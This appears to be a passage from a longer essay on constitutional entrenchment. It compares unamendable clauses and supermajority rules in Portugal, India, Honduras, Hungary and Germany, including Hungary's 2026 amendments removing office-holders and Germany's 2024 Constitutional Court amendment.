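Portugal showed in 1989 that a parliament can remove an unamendable principle by amending the list that protects it. Its 1976 constitution, written two years after a revolution, made collective ownership of the means of production one of these principles. By the late 1980s this conflicted with the rules of the European Community, which Portugal had joined, so parliament removed the principle from the list in Article 288. Nobody asked the Constitutional Court to review the change, so it never ruled on whether it was lawful.

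Lawyers disagree about whether parliament may repeal an unamendable clause and then change what it protected. Some accept this if parliament takes the two steps separately. Others see no point in requiring two votes when one would have the same result. Roznai, in *Amending ‘Unamendable’ Provisions*, rejects both positions and argues that judges should treat every such clause as protecting itself, even if its drafters did not write that down. Otherwise, he thinks, the clause would be almost meaningless, although it would still force parliament to hold another vote and defend the change in public, and might make it hesitate.

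Drafters can avoid relying on sympathetic judges by listing an unamendable clause among the provisions it protects. Posner and Vermeule's two-thirds rule for the bicycle ban had to cover itself for the same reason. Article 79(3) doesn't list itself, although most German constitutional lawyers read it as if it did. The constitutions of Honduras, Armenia and Bosnia and Herzegovina expressly protect their own unamendable clauses.

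A governing majority could abuse self-protection by passing an amendment and declaring it unamendable. Bangladesh's parliament tried this in 2011 with a long list of "basic provisions". Roznai argues that such a declaration can't bind a later parliament, which has the same amending power and can use it to undo the change. On his view, only the makers of the original constitution could have imposed such a limit. If he is right, the coalition with 67 of 100 seats couldn't use the most extreme form of entrenchment, though it could still write a two-thirds rule into the constitution.

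### India's unwritten limit

India's constitution of 1950 contains no unamendable clause. To amend it, Parliament needs the votes of two-thirds of those voting in each house and a majority of that house's total membership. Some changes also need the consent of half the state legislatures. In 1967 the Supreme Court held by 6 to 5 that Parliament could not take away fundamental rights. After winning a large majority in 1971, Indira Gandhi's government passed amendments to reverse that ruling and to shield its land reforms and nationalisations from the courts.

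Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged laws that limited how much land the monastery could own. In April 1973, the judges decided by 7 to 6 that Parliament may amend any article, including those on fundamental rights, but may not alter the constitution's "basic structure". They reasoned that to amend something is to change it while it remains the same thing. The judges in the majority gave different lists of what the basic structure contains, but democracy, secularism, federalism and the separation of powers recurred. Justice H. R. Khanna, who provided the seventh vote, borrowed part of his reasoning from Germany. Roznai notes that he quoted the German scholar Dietrich Conrad, who had argued that an amending body cannot change the pillars that support its own authority.

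The government could not easily overturn the ruling, so it changed the court's leadership. The day after the ruling, it chose A. N. Ray, who had dissented, as the next Chief Justice. It passed over the three most senior judges, who had all voted with the majority and who then resigned.

In June 1975 a high court annulled Gandhi's election to Parliament because of campaign violations, and within two weeks she secured a state of emergency. With many opposition members in prison, Parliament passed an amendment that put disputes over the prime minister's election beyond the reach of the courts and declared hers valid. In November the Supreme Court applied the doctrine and struck down that part of the amendment. It still upheld her election, because Parliament had also changed the election law retroactively and the judges accepted the change. Days later Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider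 the 1973 ruling, but he dissolved the bench after two days of argument.

Parliament then tried something close to the first step of the two-step evasion. In 1976 it passed an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. The Supreme Court struck down both parts in *Minerva Mills* (1980), holding that Parliament could not use a limited power to make that power unlimited, which meant that Parliament could not remove the unwritten limit by amendment.

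### The 2015 ruling on judicial appointments

The Indian constitution lets the president, who acts on the government's advice, appoint senior judges after consulting the Chief Justice. In 1993 the Supreme Court interpreted "consultation" to mean that the judges' opinion prevails. Since 1998 the Chief Justice and the four next most senior judges, known as the collegium, have chosen candidates for the Supreme Court. The government may send a name back once, but must accept it if the collegium repeats it.

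In 2014 Parliament amended the constitution to replace this system with a National Judicial Appointments Commission. Nobody in either house voted against the amendment, and more than half of the state legislatures ratified it. The commission had six members: the Chief Justice, the next two most senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". The prime minister, the Chief Justice and the leader of the opposition were to choose the eminent persons together. Under an accompanying statute, any two members could block a candidate. In October 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the amendment and the statute by 4 to 1 and restored the collegium.

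One can read this as the defence of an independent court. The government is the country's largest litigant, and it had punished judges before, passing over the three in 1973 and Khanna in 1977, after he alone dissented from a ruling that let it detain people without judicial review during the emergency. Under the new rules, the law minister and one eminent person could together have vetoed any candidate the judges wanted. The amendment also left the commission's procedure to ordinary legislation, so a later government could have changed the voting rules with a simple majority.

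But the judges were also ruling on their own power, which the court had created in 1993 from a text that required only consultation. The government would have held one of the commission's six seats, and any two of the three judges on it could have kept out a government loyalist. The judges would have lost the power to get their own candidates appointed over other members' objections. Justice Jasti Chelameswar argued in his dissent that the basic structure includes judicial independence but not judges' control over appointments, and he criticised the collegium's secrecy. Even the majority conceded that the collegium needed improvement and invited proposals.

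The danger was real, but the two-member veto was in the statute, so the judges could have struck down only the veto and kept the commission, with a warning about future changes to its procedure. They went further than the independence of the courts required when they restored their own system in full. The ruling also left the government with influence over appointments, because the collegium system sets no enforceable deadline for them. Governments have held back names for months or years, which gives them some of the power over vacancies that the government had over the five-seat regulator.

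### Honduras: a strict clause and a new set of judges

The Honduran constitution of 1982 banned former presidents from ever holding the office again. Article 374 made this ban, the amendment procedure and Article 374 itself unamendable, so legislators could not lift the ban by amending Article 374 first. Under Article 239, an official who proposed changing the ban would immediately lose office and could not hold another for ten years.

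President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding poll for 28 June 2009. It would have asked Hondurans whether the general election that November should include a vote on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to stay in power. He denied it, and the timing partly supports him, because voters would have elected his successor on the same day as any vote on an assembly. The courts ruled the poll illegal, but he kept preparing for it.

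On the morning of the poll, soldiers seized Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The Supreme Court had issued a warrant for his arrest, but the constitution prohibits sending a Honduran into exile. Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya called a forgery and replaced him with its own president. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras within a week. A Honduran truth commission later concluded that Zelaya had broken the law and that his removal was a coup.

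The term limit remained in force after these events but ended six years later without an amendment. In December 2012, Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber after they had ruled against a law on purging the police, and appointed replacements. Juan Orlando Hernández of the conservative National Party, who led Congress at the time, became president of the country in January 2014. Members of Congress, mostly from his party, and a former president asked the chamber to lift the ban on re-election.

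In April 2015 the chamber declared the ban inapplicable. The judges held that it violated freedom of expression and the right to take part in politics, relying partly on the American Convention on Human Rights. The punishment for merely proposing a change was hard to reconcile with free speech, but the judges could have removed it and kept the term limit. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, advised that the convention contains no right to indefinite presidential re-election. By then Hernández had already won a second term, in the Honduran election of November 2017. The count was so irregular that the head of the Organization of American States called for a new vote.

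Honduras had one of the strictest unamendable clauses drafters could write, and judges used constitutional reasoning to remove it. Such a clause depends on the independence of the judges who interpret it. In Honduras, Congress could dismiss those judges by a vote, unlawfully or not, and nobody was able to reverse it. India's doctrine was not written in the constitution, but it survived in 1975 because enough judges were still willing to rule against the prime minister, even after her government had chosen the chief justice.

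### How courts have used this power

*Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, a conference paper by the political scientist Michael Hein, examines 114 decisions in which European courts reviewed constitutional amendments between 1945 and 2016. In 28 of them, courts struck down an amendment under a clause that made part of the constitution unamendable or especially hard to amend. Most of these rulings came from Central and Eastern Europe, including Turkey, after 1990. Hein judged that only about a third protected constitutional essentials such as democracy or human rights, and that most of the rest restricted democratic self-government without justification.

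A companion paper covering a wider set of 153 decisions found that courts usually leave amendments alone. Hein, in *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments*, attributes the harmful rulings mainly to a country's level of democracy, the fragmentation of its party system and the politicisation of judicial appointments. Sorting rulings into good and bad ones takes political judgement, and the figures can't include amendments that nobody proposed because a clause barred them. Still, if how judges are appointed affects how they use the power, these clauses will work worst where politicians have the most influence over the courts.

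A Turkish case that Suteu discusses shows how rulings based on unamendable clauses can go wrong. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled an amendment meant to let women wear headscarves at universities, which 411 of the 550 members of parliament had supported. The constitution allowed the court to review only the form of amendments, but the court based its ruling on the unamendable principle of secularism.

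In 2009 Czech politicians agreed to hold an early election after the government lost a confidence vote. They passed a one-off constitutional act to shorten parliament's term, by 172 votes to 9 in the lower house and 56 to 8 in the Senate. A member who would have lost his seat early complained, and the Constitutional Court annulled the act. It held that a rule for one occasion was not a genuine constitutional amendment and violated the unamendable requirements of a democratic state under the rule of law. The judges compared the danger to Weimar. Suteu finds that hard to believe because parliament was cutting its own term short with almost everybody's agreement. The election took place in 2010 instead, and by then the Social Democrats, who had led the polls, had lost much of their support.

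Suteu concludes that unamendable clauses sometimes fail or have the opposite of their intended effect. She thinks the clauses are most likely to be misused in fragile democracies, which are also the most likely to adopt them. Germany's court has been more careful, but it also works in a much more stable democracy.

### Who may speak for the people

Even a well-judged ruling can be criticized for overriding a very large majority. Richard Albert's *Constitutional Handcuffs* (2010) argues that absolute entrenchment undermines the participation that gives constitutionalism its meaning, and proposes marking some provisions as special without prohibiting their amendment. Roznai's *Necrocracy or Democracy?* lists further objections, including that past generations bind the present one, that judges gain power over a society's values, and that people who can't change a rule lawfully may turn to revolution.

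Roznai bases his answer on a distinction that goes back to the French Revolution. The people have the power to make a constitution, which he calls the primary constituent power. Parliament has only a secondary power to amend it, as the people's agent. An agent must obey the terms of its appointment and cannot destroy what it was appointed to look after. An unamendable clause therefore restricts parliament but leaves the people free to adopt a different constitution. In Roznai's view, a later amendment doesn't override the clause the way a later statute overrides an earlier one, because the clause comes from a higher authority.

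The argument is convincing against a parliament that wants to abolish elections, but weaker on who the people are and how to recognise their decision. Germans never voted on the Basic Law in 1949. A council of delegates from the state parliaments wrote it under Allied occupation, and the state parliaments ratified it, except Bavaria's, which rejected it but accepted that it would be binding. It isn't obvious that those delegates spoke for the people in a way that two-thirds of a freely elected Bundestag cannot. Roznai accepts that foreign powers imposed some constitutions and that even constitution-making needs representatives, which makes the line between the power to make a constitution and the power to amend it less clear than his theory requires.

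Zelaya's proposed assembly was, on its face, the route that Roznai leaves open, an appeal to the voters to make a new constitution. His opponents thought he was using that appeal to get around a rule he disliked. Both descriptions could have been true, and the Honduran constitution had no procedure for distinguishing them. Germany's Basic Law does a little better, since Article 146 provides that the Basic Law will expire when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. But the article doesn't specify who would draft that constitution or what majority would have to approve it.

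## Two-thirds laws in Hungary

Hungary's parliament can amend any part of the constitution, but it needs two-thirds of the votes to do so. The same requirement covers certain statutes on subjects such as elections, political parties, citizenship and the courts. Hungarians used to call these statutes two-thirds laws, and since 2012 their official name has been cardinal laws. The communists and opposition groups who negotiated the transition to democracy in 1989 relied on the two-thirds requirement, which is milder than an unamendable clause, to force compromise. A government with an ordinary majority would have to win over some of its opponents before it could rewrite the rules they all competed under.

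A long list of two-thirds laws can also paralyse a government. After the first free election, in 1990, the largest party held just over two-fifths of the seats. Its leaders agreed with the largest opposition party to shorten the list, because otherwise they would have needed opposition votes for much of their ordinary programme.

Amending Hungary's constitution takes the votes of two-thirds of all members of Parliament (Article S), while passing a cardinal law takes two-thirds of the members present (Article T). Parliament has 199 seats, so an amendment always needs 133 votes. A cardinal law needs 133 only if everyone attends, and since Parliament can vote once 100 members are present, 67 votes could in theory be enough. An opposition walkout therefore lowers the number of votes the government needs for a cardinal law, but not for an amendment.

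### How 53 per cent of the vote became 71 per cent of the seats

A two-thirds requirement works only if no party wins two-thirds of the seats alone. The legal scholar Beáta Bakó points out in *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a single party or electoral alliance has won that share in each of five consecutive elections.

| Election | Winner | Share of list votes | Seats | Share of seats |
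|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 263 of 386 | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 135 of 199 | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 of 199 | 71% |

(Fidesz ran each time with a small Christian Democratic ally, the KDNP.)

Hungary's electoral system can give a party two-thirds of the seats in Parliament without two-thirds of the vote. In the present Parliament, 106 members win single constituencies and the other 93 come from party lists, so a party that finishes narrowly first in most constituencies gets a much larger share of the seats than of the vote. Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, increased this advantage after it took power in 2010. It abolished the second round of voting in constituencies, so a candidate can now win with a third of the vote if the others split the rest. It also credited party lists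 with votes that their winning candidates had not needed. But the old rules had already given Fidesz 68 per cent of the seats for 53 per cent of the vote in 2010.

In April 2026 the bonus went to Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar. *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* (Uitz 2026) reports that Tisza won 141 of 199 seats with the support of 53 per cent of voters. A strictly proportional system would have given it about 105 seats, enough to govern but 28 short of two-thirds. Fidesz and the KDNP now have 52 seats and the far-right Mi Hazánk has six. Their combined 58 seats are nine short of the 67 needed to block an amendment.

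The two-thirds requirement did constrain Fidesz for a while, after it lost two by-elections in 2015 and dropped to 131 seats, two short of two-thirds. In November 2016 the government tried to amend the constitution against European refugee quotas, but the amendment got only 131 votes and failed. Jobbik, another right-wing party, agreed with the aim but withheld its support because it wanted the government to stop selling residence permits to rich foreigners. In the same month Fidesz had to make a deal with a small green party to elect four judges to the Constitutional Court.

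### What Fidesz put out of reach

Fidesz kept the two-thirds rule after 2010 and extended it to more areas. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, counts around 35 areas that the constitution reserved for cardinal laws. Many of them, such as taxation and family policy, had little to do with the rules of political competition. Bakó adds pensions and migration to these examples, and argues that Fidesz was cementing its policy preferences, expecting that a later government with a simple majority could not change them. In the year before the 2026 election, Fidesz also used cardinal laws to restrict rights. One let the justice minister suspend the citizenship of Hungarians who also held a non-EU passport if they threatened public order.

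Fidesz also used long terms to entrench its appointees. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, describes how the party took over the Constitutional Court. Fidesz raised the number of judges from 11 to 15, lengthened their terms from nine years to 12 and abolished the retirement age of 70. A committee on which each parliamentary party had an equal voice used to nominate the judges. Fidesz replaced it with one that mirrored the parties' strength in Parliament, so Fidesz could nominate and elect judges without consulting other parties.

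The heads of the supreme court (the Kúria) and the office that administers the courts got nine-year terms. The Prosecutor General also serves nine years and, under a 2011 law, stays in office until two-thirds of Parliament elects a successor. A party that lost power but kept a third of the seats could therefore keep its prosecutor in place by refusing to vote for anyone else.

### If Tisza had won 110 seats

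Suppose Tisza had won 110 seats, a comfortable majority in most parliaments. It could have formed a government and repealed ordinary statutes. For the following it would have needed 23 votes from its opponents, if everyone attended:

- any change to the constitution, including the terms of office written into it
- the election law, and with it the bonus for the largest party
- cardinal rules on taxes, pensions, family support, farmland and state assets
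- the laws on the courts, the prosecution service, the Constitutional Court and the media authority
- the laws on citizenship, political parties and local government
- the election of constitutional judges and of the heads of the Kúria, the prosecution service and the State Audit Office

A Budget Council on which Fidesz appointees sat could also have vetoed the budget, and the president may dissolve Parliament if it has not adopted a budget by the end of March. A Fidesz majority had elected the president, Tamás Sulyok, in 2024 for five years. His term would have run until 2029, when a simple majority could have replaced him, because the constitution required two-thirds only in the first round of a presidential election.

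The opposition could have blocked a cardinal law only if at least 56 of its 89 members were present. With 55 present, the government's 110 votes would have been exactly two-thirds of those in the chamber, enough to pass the law.

Tisza won 141 seats, eight more than it needed for a two-thirds majority, because of an electoral system that Fidesz had adjusted in its own favour. With 110 seats, it would have been unable to change the two-thirds laws, like the new majority in the earlier 100-seat example.

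### The two amendments of 2026

In June 2026 Tisza quickly used its two-thirds majority to pass the 16th Amendment, which limits prime ministers to eight years in office. Years already served count, so Orbán cannot return to the post. Uitz reads the limit partly as self-restraint, since it will also apply to Magyar. That is fair, but the limit barred Orbán immediately and cannot affect Magyar before 2034, and any future two-thirds majority can repeal it.

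The 17th Amendment went much further. The government published it on 22 June and Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with all 52 members of Fidesz and the KDNP absent, as Népszava's *Megszavazták az Alaptörvény 17. módosítását, Sulyok Tamás búcsúzhat a köztársasági elnöki posztjától* (2026) reported. According to Gizińska, it made these main changes:

- It ended Sulyok's term. His successor serves until a new constitution takes effect, or for at most five years.
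- It cut the terms of constitutional judges from 12 years to nine, without re-election, and restored the retirement age of 70 for sitting judges too. The judges again choose their own president and may review budget and tax laws without the earlier restrictions.
- It shortened the terms of the heads of the Kúria and the courts office from nine years to six and gave judges more say in choosing them.
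- It took tax policy, public finances, state assets and farmland sales off the list of cardinal subjects, and abolished the Budget Council's veto.
- It barred people who have served 12 years in Parliament from standing again, counting past service.

Some of these changes limit Tisza itself. If it loses the next election, a simple majority can undo its tax policy, which would have taken two-thirds under the old list. But the amendment wrote a new office for recovering misused public assets into the constitution, so only two-thirds of Parliament can remove it. Fidesz objects that the office has very wide powers and that people have limited means of appeal, according to Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026).

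Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July and was out of office by 20 July. The age limit removed four constitutional judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt. A fifth, the former Fidesz minister Csaba Hende, had to leave because he had spent 12 years in Parliament, as the Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi explained in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026). Fidesz had elected 11 of the court's 15 judges without opposition support, and six of those 11 remained after these departures.

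On 15 September Parliament began voting on five new Constitutional Court judges, all nominated by Tisza. Fidesz and the KDNP called the procedure illegitimate and walked out before the vote, according to Infostart's *Elfogadta az Országgyűlés az ügynökakták szabályozását, megkezdődött az alkotmánybírák megválasztása* (2026). The amendment changed how long judges serve, but a party with two-thirds of the seats could still choose them alone. In October the same majority decided which opposition parties would be represented on the Media Council, the broadcasting regulator. It elected Mi Hazánk's nominee and again rejected those of Fidesz and the KDNP, according to Infostart's *Elfogadták a gyermekvédelmi törvényt is* (2026).

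### Was it right to remove the office-holders?

Magyar's government argues that winning an election, even by this margin, did not give it real control, because Fidesz had left loyalists in offices whose terms outlasted its own, and they could obstruct everything voters had just chosen. It points to Poland, where the president's vetoes blocked similar reforms after 2023. The government also accuses Sulyok of failing to defend the constitution under Orbán, and polls show around 70 per cent support for his removal. It presents the amendment as a temporary measure until Hungarians have been properly consulted on a new constitution.

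The Budget Council posed a real danger, but abolishing its veto dealt with that. The case against Sulyok is weaker than the comparison with Poland suggests. Poland's government lacked the votes to override its president, whereas a Hungarian majority can pass a returned law again. It did so twice that autumn with laws returned by Sulyok's successor. In November, for instance, Parliament again passed a law on investigating politicians' wealth, without changing a word, according to Infostart's *Baka András visszaküldte, az Országgyűlés elfogadta* (2026). Sulyok could have sent laws to the Constitutional Court, but the amendment was replacing a third of that court anyway.

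Sulyok also said he was willing to support the new government's programme. According to the Helsinki Committee, the philosopher János Kis thought this counted against him, because a president who signs whatever any government sends him lacks the integrity the office requires. This argument has some merit as a judgement on Sulyok's record, but it is an unsatisfactory test for removal, because he would have failed it whether he obstructed the government or cooperated with it.

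Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepted that the government had a mandate to repair the damage but objected to its methods. The public had five days to comment on sweeping constitutional changes, and the government chose not to use the constitution's existing procedure for impeaching a president. However, that procedure ends in the Constitutional Court, which Polt still headed. The government could have changed the court first and then impeached President Sulyok, but an impeachment before judges it had just appointed would hardly have looked impartial.

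Human Rights Watch also compared the retirement age of 70 with Fidesz's 2011 law, which forced out senior judges by lowering the retirement age to 62. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled it unlawful in 2012. The two measures are only partly alike, because Tisza restored an age limit that Fidesz had lifted in 2013 to keep five of its preferred judges in office, and the constitutional lawyer Pál Sonnevend notes that such limits are usual in Western European constitutional courts. But both governments applied the new age to people already in office, who had reason to expect to serve their full terms.

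Before the government published its text, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee had argued that some removals could be justified. It wrote that security of tenure exists to protect the rule of law and may give way when officials would use it to prevent the rule of law from being restored. It said that even removal by legislation, without appeal, might be acceptable if nothing milder would work. Its conditions included detailed reasons about what each person had done, an open procedure, and new appointment rules that prevent the next government from capturing the institutions again.

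Gizińska reports that the Committee then criticised the amendment for undermining legal certainty and allowing future majorities to shorten terms as they pleased. By the Committee's own conditions, this criticism seems right. Večernji list's *Mađarski predsjednik potpisao zakon koji završava njegov mandat* reports that the amendment gave society's "serious" loss of confidence in Sulyok as its reason. Any new government could give the same reason for removing any official its opponents appointed. The consultation was also short, and the appointment rules still let one party with a two-thirds majority fill the court.

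Fidesz calls the amendment revenge. Hidvéghi argues that if Sulyok had broken the law, the government could have started proceedings against him, and that it wrote a rule for one person because it had no lawful ground. Fidesz also objects to the limit on parliamentary service, which will stop 22 of the 52 Fidesz and KDNP members from standing again. The limit has almost no effect on Tisza, which has been in Parliament only since 2026. Fidesz has little credibility when it objects to rules made for particular people, because in 2024 its majority changed the qualifications for constitutional judges so that Hende could become one. Its complaint can still be correct, and the rule that removed Hende looks as tailored to him as the 2024 change.

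Tímea Drinóczi had warned of this the day after the election, in *Two-Thirds Majority Is Essential but Not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She wrote that a constitutional majority makes change possible but does not settle how to carry it out, and she wanted slower and more open lawmaking than under Fidesz.

### What Baka v. Hungary rules out

The main European precedent on removing an office-holder by constitutional amendment is also Hungarian. In 2009 Parliament elected András Baka, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, as president of the Supreme Court for six years. He publicly criticised the Orbán government's judicial reforms, including the lower retirement age. The new constitution renamed the court and ended his term on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. He couldn't stand again because a new rule required five years' service as a judge in Hungary, and his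 17 years in Strasbourg didn't count.

In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had breached András Baka's freedom of expression by removing him as president of its Supreme Court for criticising judicial reforms. It also found that Hungary had denied him access to a court, because he could not challenge a dismissal that Parliament had written into the constitution. A government bound by the European Convention on Human Rights therefore cannot escape the court's review by writing a dismissal into its constitution.

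The ruling does not prohibit every early removal. A state may deny an official access to a court if national law expressly excludes it for that office and the state has an objective justification. In *Gyulumyan and Others v. Armenia* (2023), which the Helsinki Committee discusses, the court accepted a constitutional reform that ended the terms of sitting constitutional judges, because the reform aimed to strengthen their court, not to remove them. It held that the right to a fair trial did not apply to their dispute. Polt and his colleagues would have to show why that judgment does not defeat their case. Sulyok's position also differs from Baka's, because he was a head of state, not a judge, and the government mainly complained about what he had failed to do in office.

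The Strasbourg court also offers judges little protection at the time they are removed. By the time of its 2016 judgment, Baka's original term would have ended. The court could award him money but could not give him his post back, and the Council of Europe later concluded that Hungary had not fully carried out the judgment, according to Realitatea's *Este oficial, Ungaria are acum un nou președinte*.

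On 11 August 2026 Parliament elected Baka president by 140 votes to 6, to replace Sulyok. Before the July vote, Baka had said that removing Sulyok was justified if it opened the way to a new constitutional order, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. In his acceptance speech he called for self-restraint and said "we cannot build the new Hungary on revenge", according to The Standard's *Hungary parliament elects former supreme court head Andras Baka as president*.

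On 29 May, while still in office, Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission for its view. According to Sereg (2026), *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, the commission planned an urgent opinion, then postponed it and scheduled its adoption for the session of 11 and 12 December 2026. The commission's opinions are not binding. In 2024 it rejected a Polish plan to replace an entire constitutional court, arguing that any majority able to amend the constitution could then threaten the judges.

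### Three alternatives to the two-thirds rule

Bakó wants to abolish most cardinal laws and force compromise mainly through a more proportional electoral system, in which parties would have to form coalitions even to pass ordinary laws. If seats had been proportional to the votes cast, no winner since 2010 would have had a two-thirds majority. But proportional seats would have forced fewer coalitions than she suggests, because Fidesz in 2010 and 2022 and Tisza in 2026 each won more than half of the list vote. Bakó would reply that people vote tactically under the present system and would spread their votes under a fairer one, which is plausible but hard to quantify. The reform also depends on Tisza, which would have to give up the bonus that won it 36 of its seats.

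Bakó would raise the threshold for a few matters. Electing a constitutional judge might take four-fifths of Parliament, or 160 votes, if the electoral system stays as it is. Tisza and Mi Hazánk together have 147, so some members of Fidesz or the KDNP would have to agree. They could also reject every candidate and leave seats empty, so Bakó wants rules that make a boycott unattractive. The Helsinki Committee suggests that the threshold could drop to two-thirds after two failed rounds. That would prevent deadlock, but a party with 141 seats could wait for two rounds to fail and then elect anyone it liked. A better fallback would give the choice to somebody outside Parliament. The Committee mentions law schools, the Academy of Sciences and the judiciary as possible nominators.

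In 1995 a Hungarian coalition with 72 per cent of the seats amended the constitution to require a four-fifths vote in Parliament to set the rules for drafting a new one. The requirement did not apply to its own repeal, so Fidesz deleted it in July 2010 with a two-thirds vote and then wrote its constitution alone. Any new four-fifths rule would have to require a four-fifths vote for its own repeal.

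Bakó's remaining proposal would require voters to approve election laws in a referendum, and a certain proportion of local governments to consent before the state took over their powers. The 2011 election law would then have needed the approval of voters, who had no seats to gain from it. Hungary's constitution currently forbids referendums on election laws, and a referendum is valid only if at least half of all eligible voters cast a valid vote. Orbán's 2016 referendum on refugee quotas failed to meet that requirement, although 98 per cent of valid votes supported him. Keeping the requirement would let opponents block a fair election law by staying at home, but without it a governing party that has just won 53 per cent of the vote may be able to approve an unfair one with only its own supporters' votes.

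## Appointments to Germany's Constitutional Court

Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to add four judges to Hungary's Constitutional Court. Until December 2024, a German government could have packed its country's court with an ordinary majority. The Basic Law provided that the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of the judges, but didn't fix their number. An ordinary statute, the Constitutional Court Act, divided the court into two senates of eight judges, gave them twelve-year terms and required a two-thirds vote to elect them. A coalition with 51 per cent of the Bundestag could have amended the Act to create a third senate, let a simple majority elect its judges and assign it the politically sensitive cases.

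### What the 2024 amendment protects

The Bundestag passed an amendment to close this gap on 19 December 2024, and the Bundesrat approved it the next day (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)*, 2024). Only the AfD had voted against it in the legal affairs committee.

| Rule | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Each house elects half of the judges | Basic Law, for the court as a whole | Basic Law, for each senate |
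| Two senates of eight judges | Ordinary law | Basic Law |
| Twelve-year term, age limit of 68, no re-election | Ordinary law | Basic Law |
| Judges stay until a successor is appointed | Ordinary law | Basic Law |
| Rulings bind all other state bodies | Ordinary law | Basic Law |
| The court is independent of the other constitutional bodies and adopts its own rules of procedure | Ordinary law | Basic Law |
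| Two-thirds vote to elect a judge | Ordinary law | Ordinary law |
| Quorum and majorities within a senate | Ordinary law | Ordinary law |
| The other house may elect after a deadlock | No such rule | Basic Law permits it, ordinary law creates it |

The amended articles, printed in the Bayerische Landeszentrale für politische Bildungsarbeit's *Beilageblatt zum Grundgesetz* (2025), do not specify a majority for electing judges. The Basic Law allows but does not require parliament to create a mechanism for deadlocks, and a simple majority could abolish it, although Schlumberger and Švedkauskas (2026), in *AfD*, say the mechanism is now enshrined in the constitution.

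The official reasons in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024) refer to attempts in other European countries to undermine constitutional courts. They also cite Article 79(3), the unamendable clause, as the reason a simple majority can no longer change these rules. This must be a slip for Article 79(2), the ordinary amendment rule, which allows a later two-thirds majority in both houses to reverse all the changes.

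Heiko Sauer, a law professor in Bonn who advised the committee, supported the amendment but thought it left too much open. In *Sachverständige Stellungnahme*, Sauer (2024) warned that a simple majority could still abolish the two-thirds vote and then fill seats with its own candidates as they became vacant. He warned that it could also create new types of proceedings and overload the court with cases. A harmless-looking rule could easily have the same effect. In committee, the AfD proposed requiring the court to give reasons whenever it declines to hear a constitutional complaint, and the court receives thousands of these a year. Other parties said this would paralyse the court, but a later majority could still pass the rule because ordinary law governs the court's procedure.

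Sauer proposed requiring the Bundesrat's consent to any change in the Constitutional Court Act, because drafters cannot foresee every line of attack. The Greens would have liked this at least for the rules on electing judges. The SPD said the parties had discussed the idea and did not think it necessary for now, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2024).

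Sauer also thought that one of the new protections, a constitutional rule making the court's rulings binding on parliament, went too far. Under such a rule, parliament may be unable to pass a similar law again unless it can show special reasons, such as a significant change in circumstances. He wanted the text to make only the actual decision in each case binding.

### A slower way to take over the court

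If a party won a majority in the Bundestag and voted to abolish the two-thirds requirement for electing judges, the Bundesrat could object. The Bundestag would need a two-thirds majority to override an objection supported by at least 46 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, but only an absolute majority if the objection had less support.

The party would still control only the Bundestag's half of the court, four seats in each senate. That could be enough for many purposes, because a senate that splits four to four cannot declare a law unconstitutional. But each of the Bundestag's eight seats comes up only once every twelve years, unless a judge leaves early or reaches the retirement age of 68. In one four-year parliament, the party could expect to fill two or three of them. Before the amendment, it could have added as many seats as it liked in its first year. A takeover would now probably take several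 elections.

Sauer and several former constitutional judges also wanted to put the two-thirds vote in the Basic Law. The CDU/CSU replied that a constitutional threshold could be used to block the election of judges, and that an emergency mechanism would only partly solve this. In a press release, the court raised no objection to the amendment and praised cross-party consensus in the election of judges (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2024). The judges found good arguments both for and against entrenching the threshold, which Sauer took as a sign that they disagreed among themselves.

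### Thuringia's missing judges

The CDU/CSU could point to Thuringia, where the AfD has enough seats to block a two-thirds vote on its own. The state parliament has 88 members, so a two-thirds majority takes 59 votes and 30 members can block it. The AfD has 32 seats, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Misstrauensvotum gegen thüringischen Ministerpräsident findet heute im Landtag statt* (2026).

Thuringia appoints judges with the help of a committee whose parliamentary members must be elected by a two-thirds vote. In January 2026 the state could not appoint any new judges because this committee was incomplete, as Volksstimme's *AfD-Treffen mit Rechtsextremisten belastet Arbeit im Landtag* reported. The AfD's nominees already had their places, but the AfD would not vote for the other parties' nominees until they had introduced themselves to its parliamentary group. The other parties refused, pointing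 out that their nominees had already appeared before the parliament's justice committee.

The dispute holding up the state's judiciary had grown to include other posts. The AfD still had no deputy president of the parliament, and the CDU said it could not vote for the AfD's latest candidate after senior AfD politicians met the Austrian far-right activist Martin Sellner in the parliament building. Two seats and a deputy's place on the state's constitutional court also needed filling. inSüdthüringen's *Heikle Mehrheitssuche* reported that the governing parties wanted a deal covering all these posts, and that the AfD had nominated the lawyer who represents its state leader, Björn Höcke, for the court. A Social Democrat said her party might have to accept an AfD judge if the person was suitable, while the Left ruled it out.

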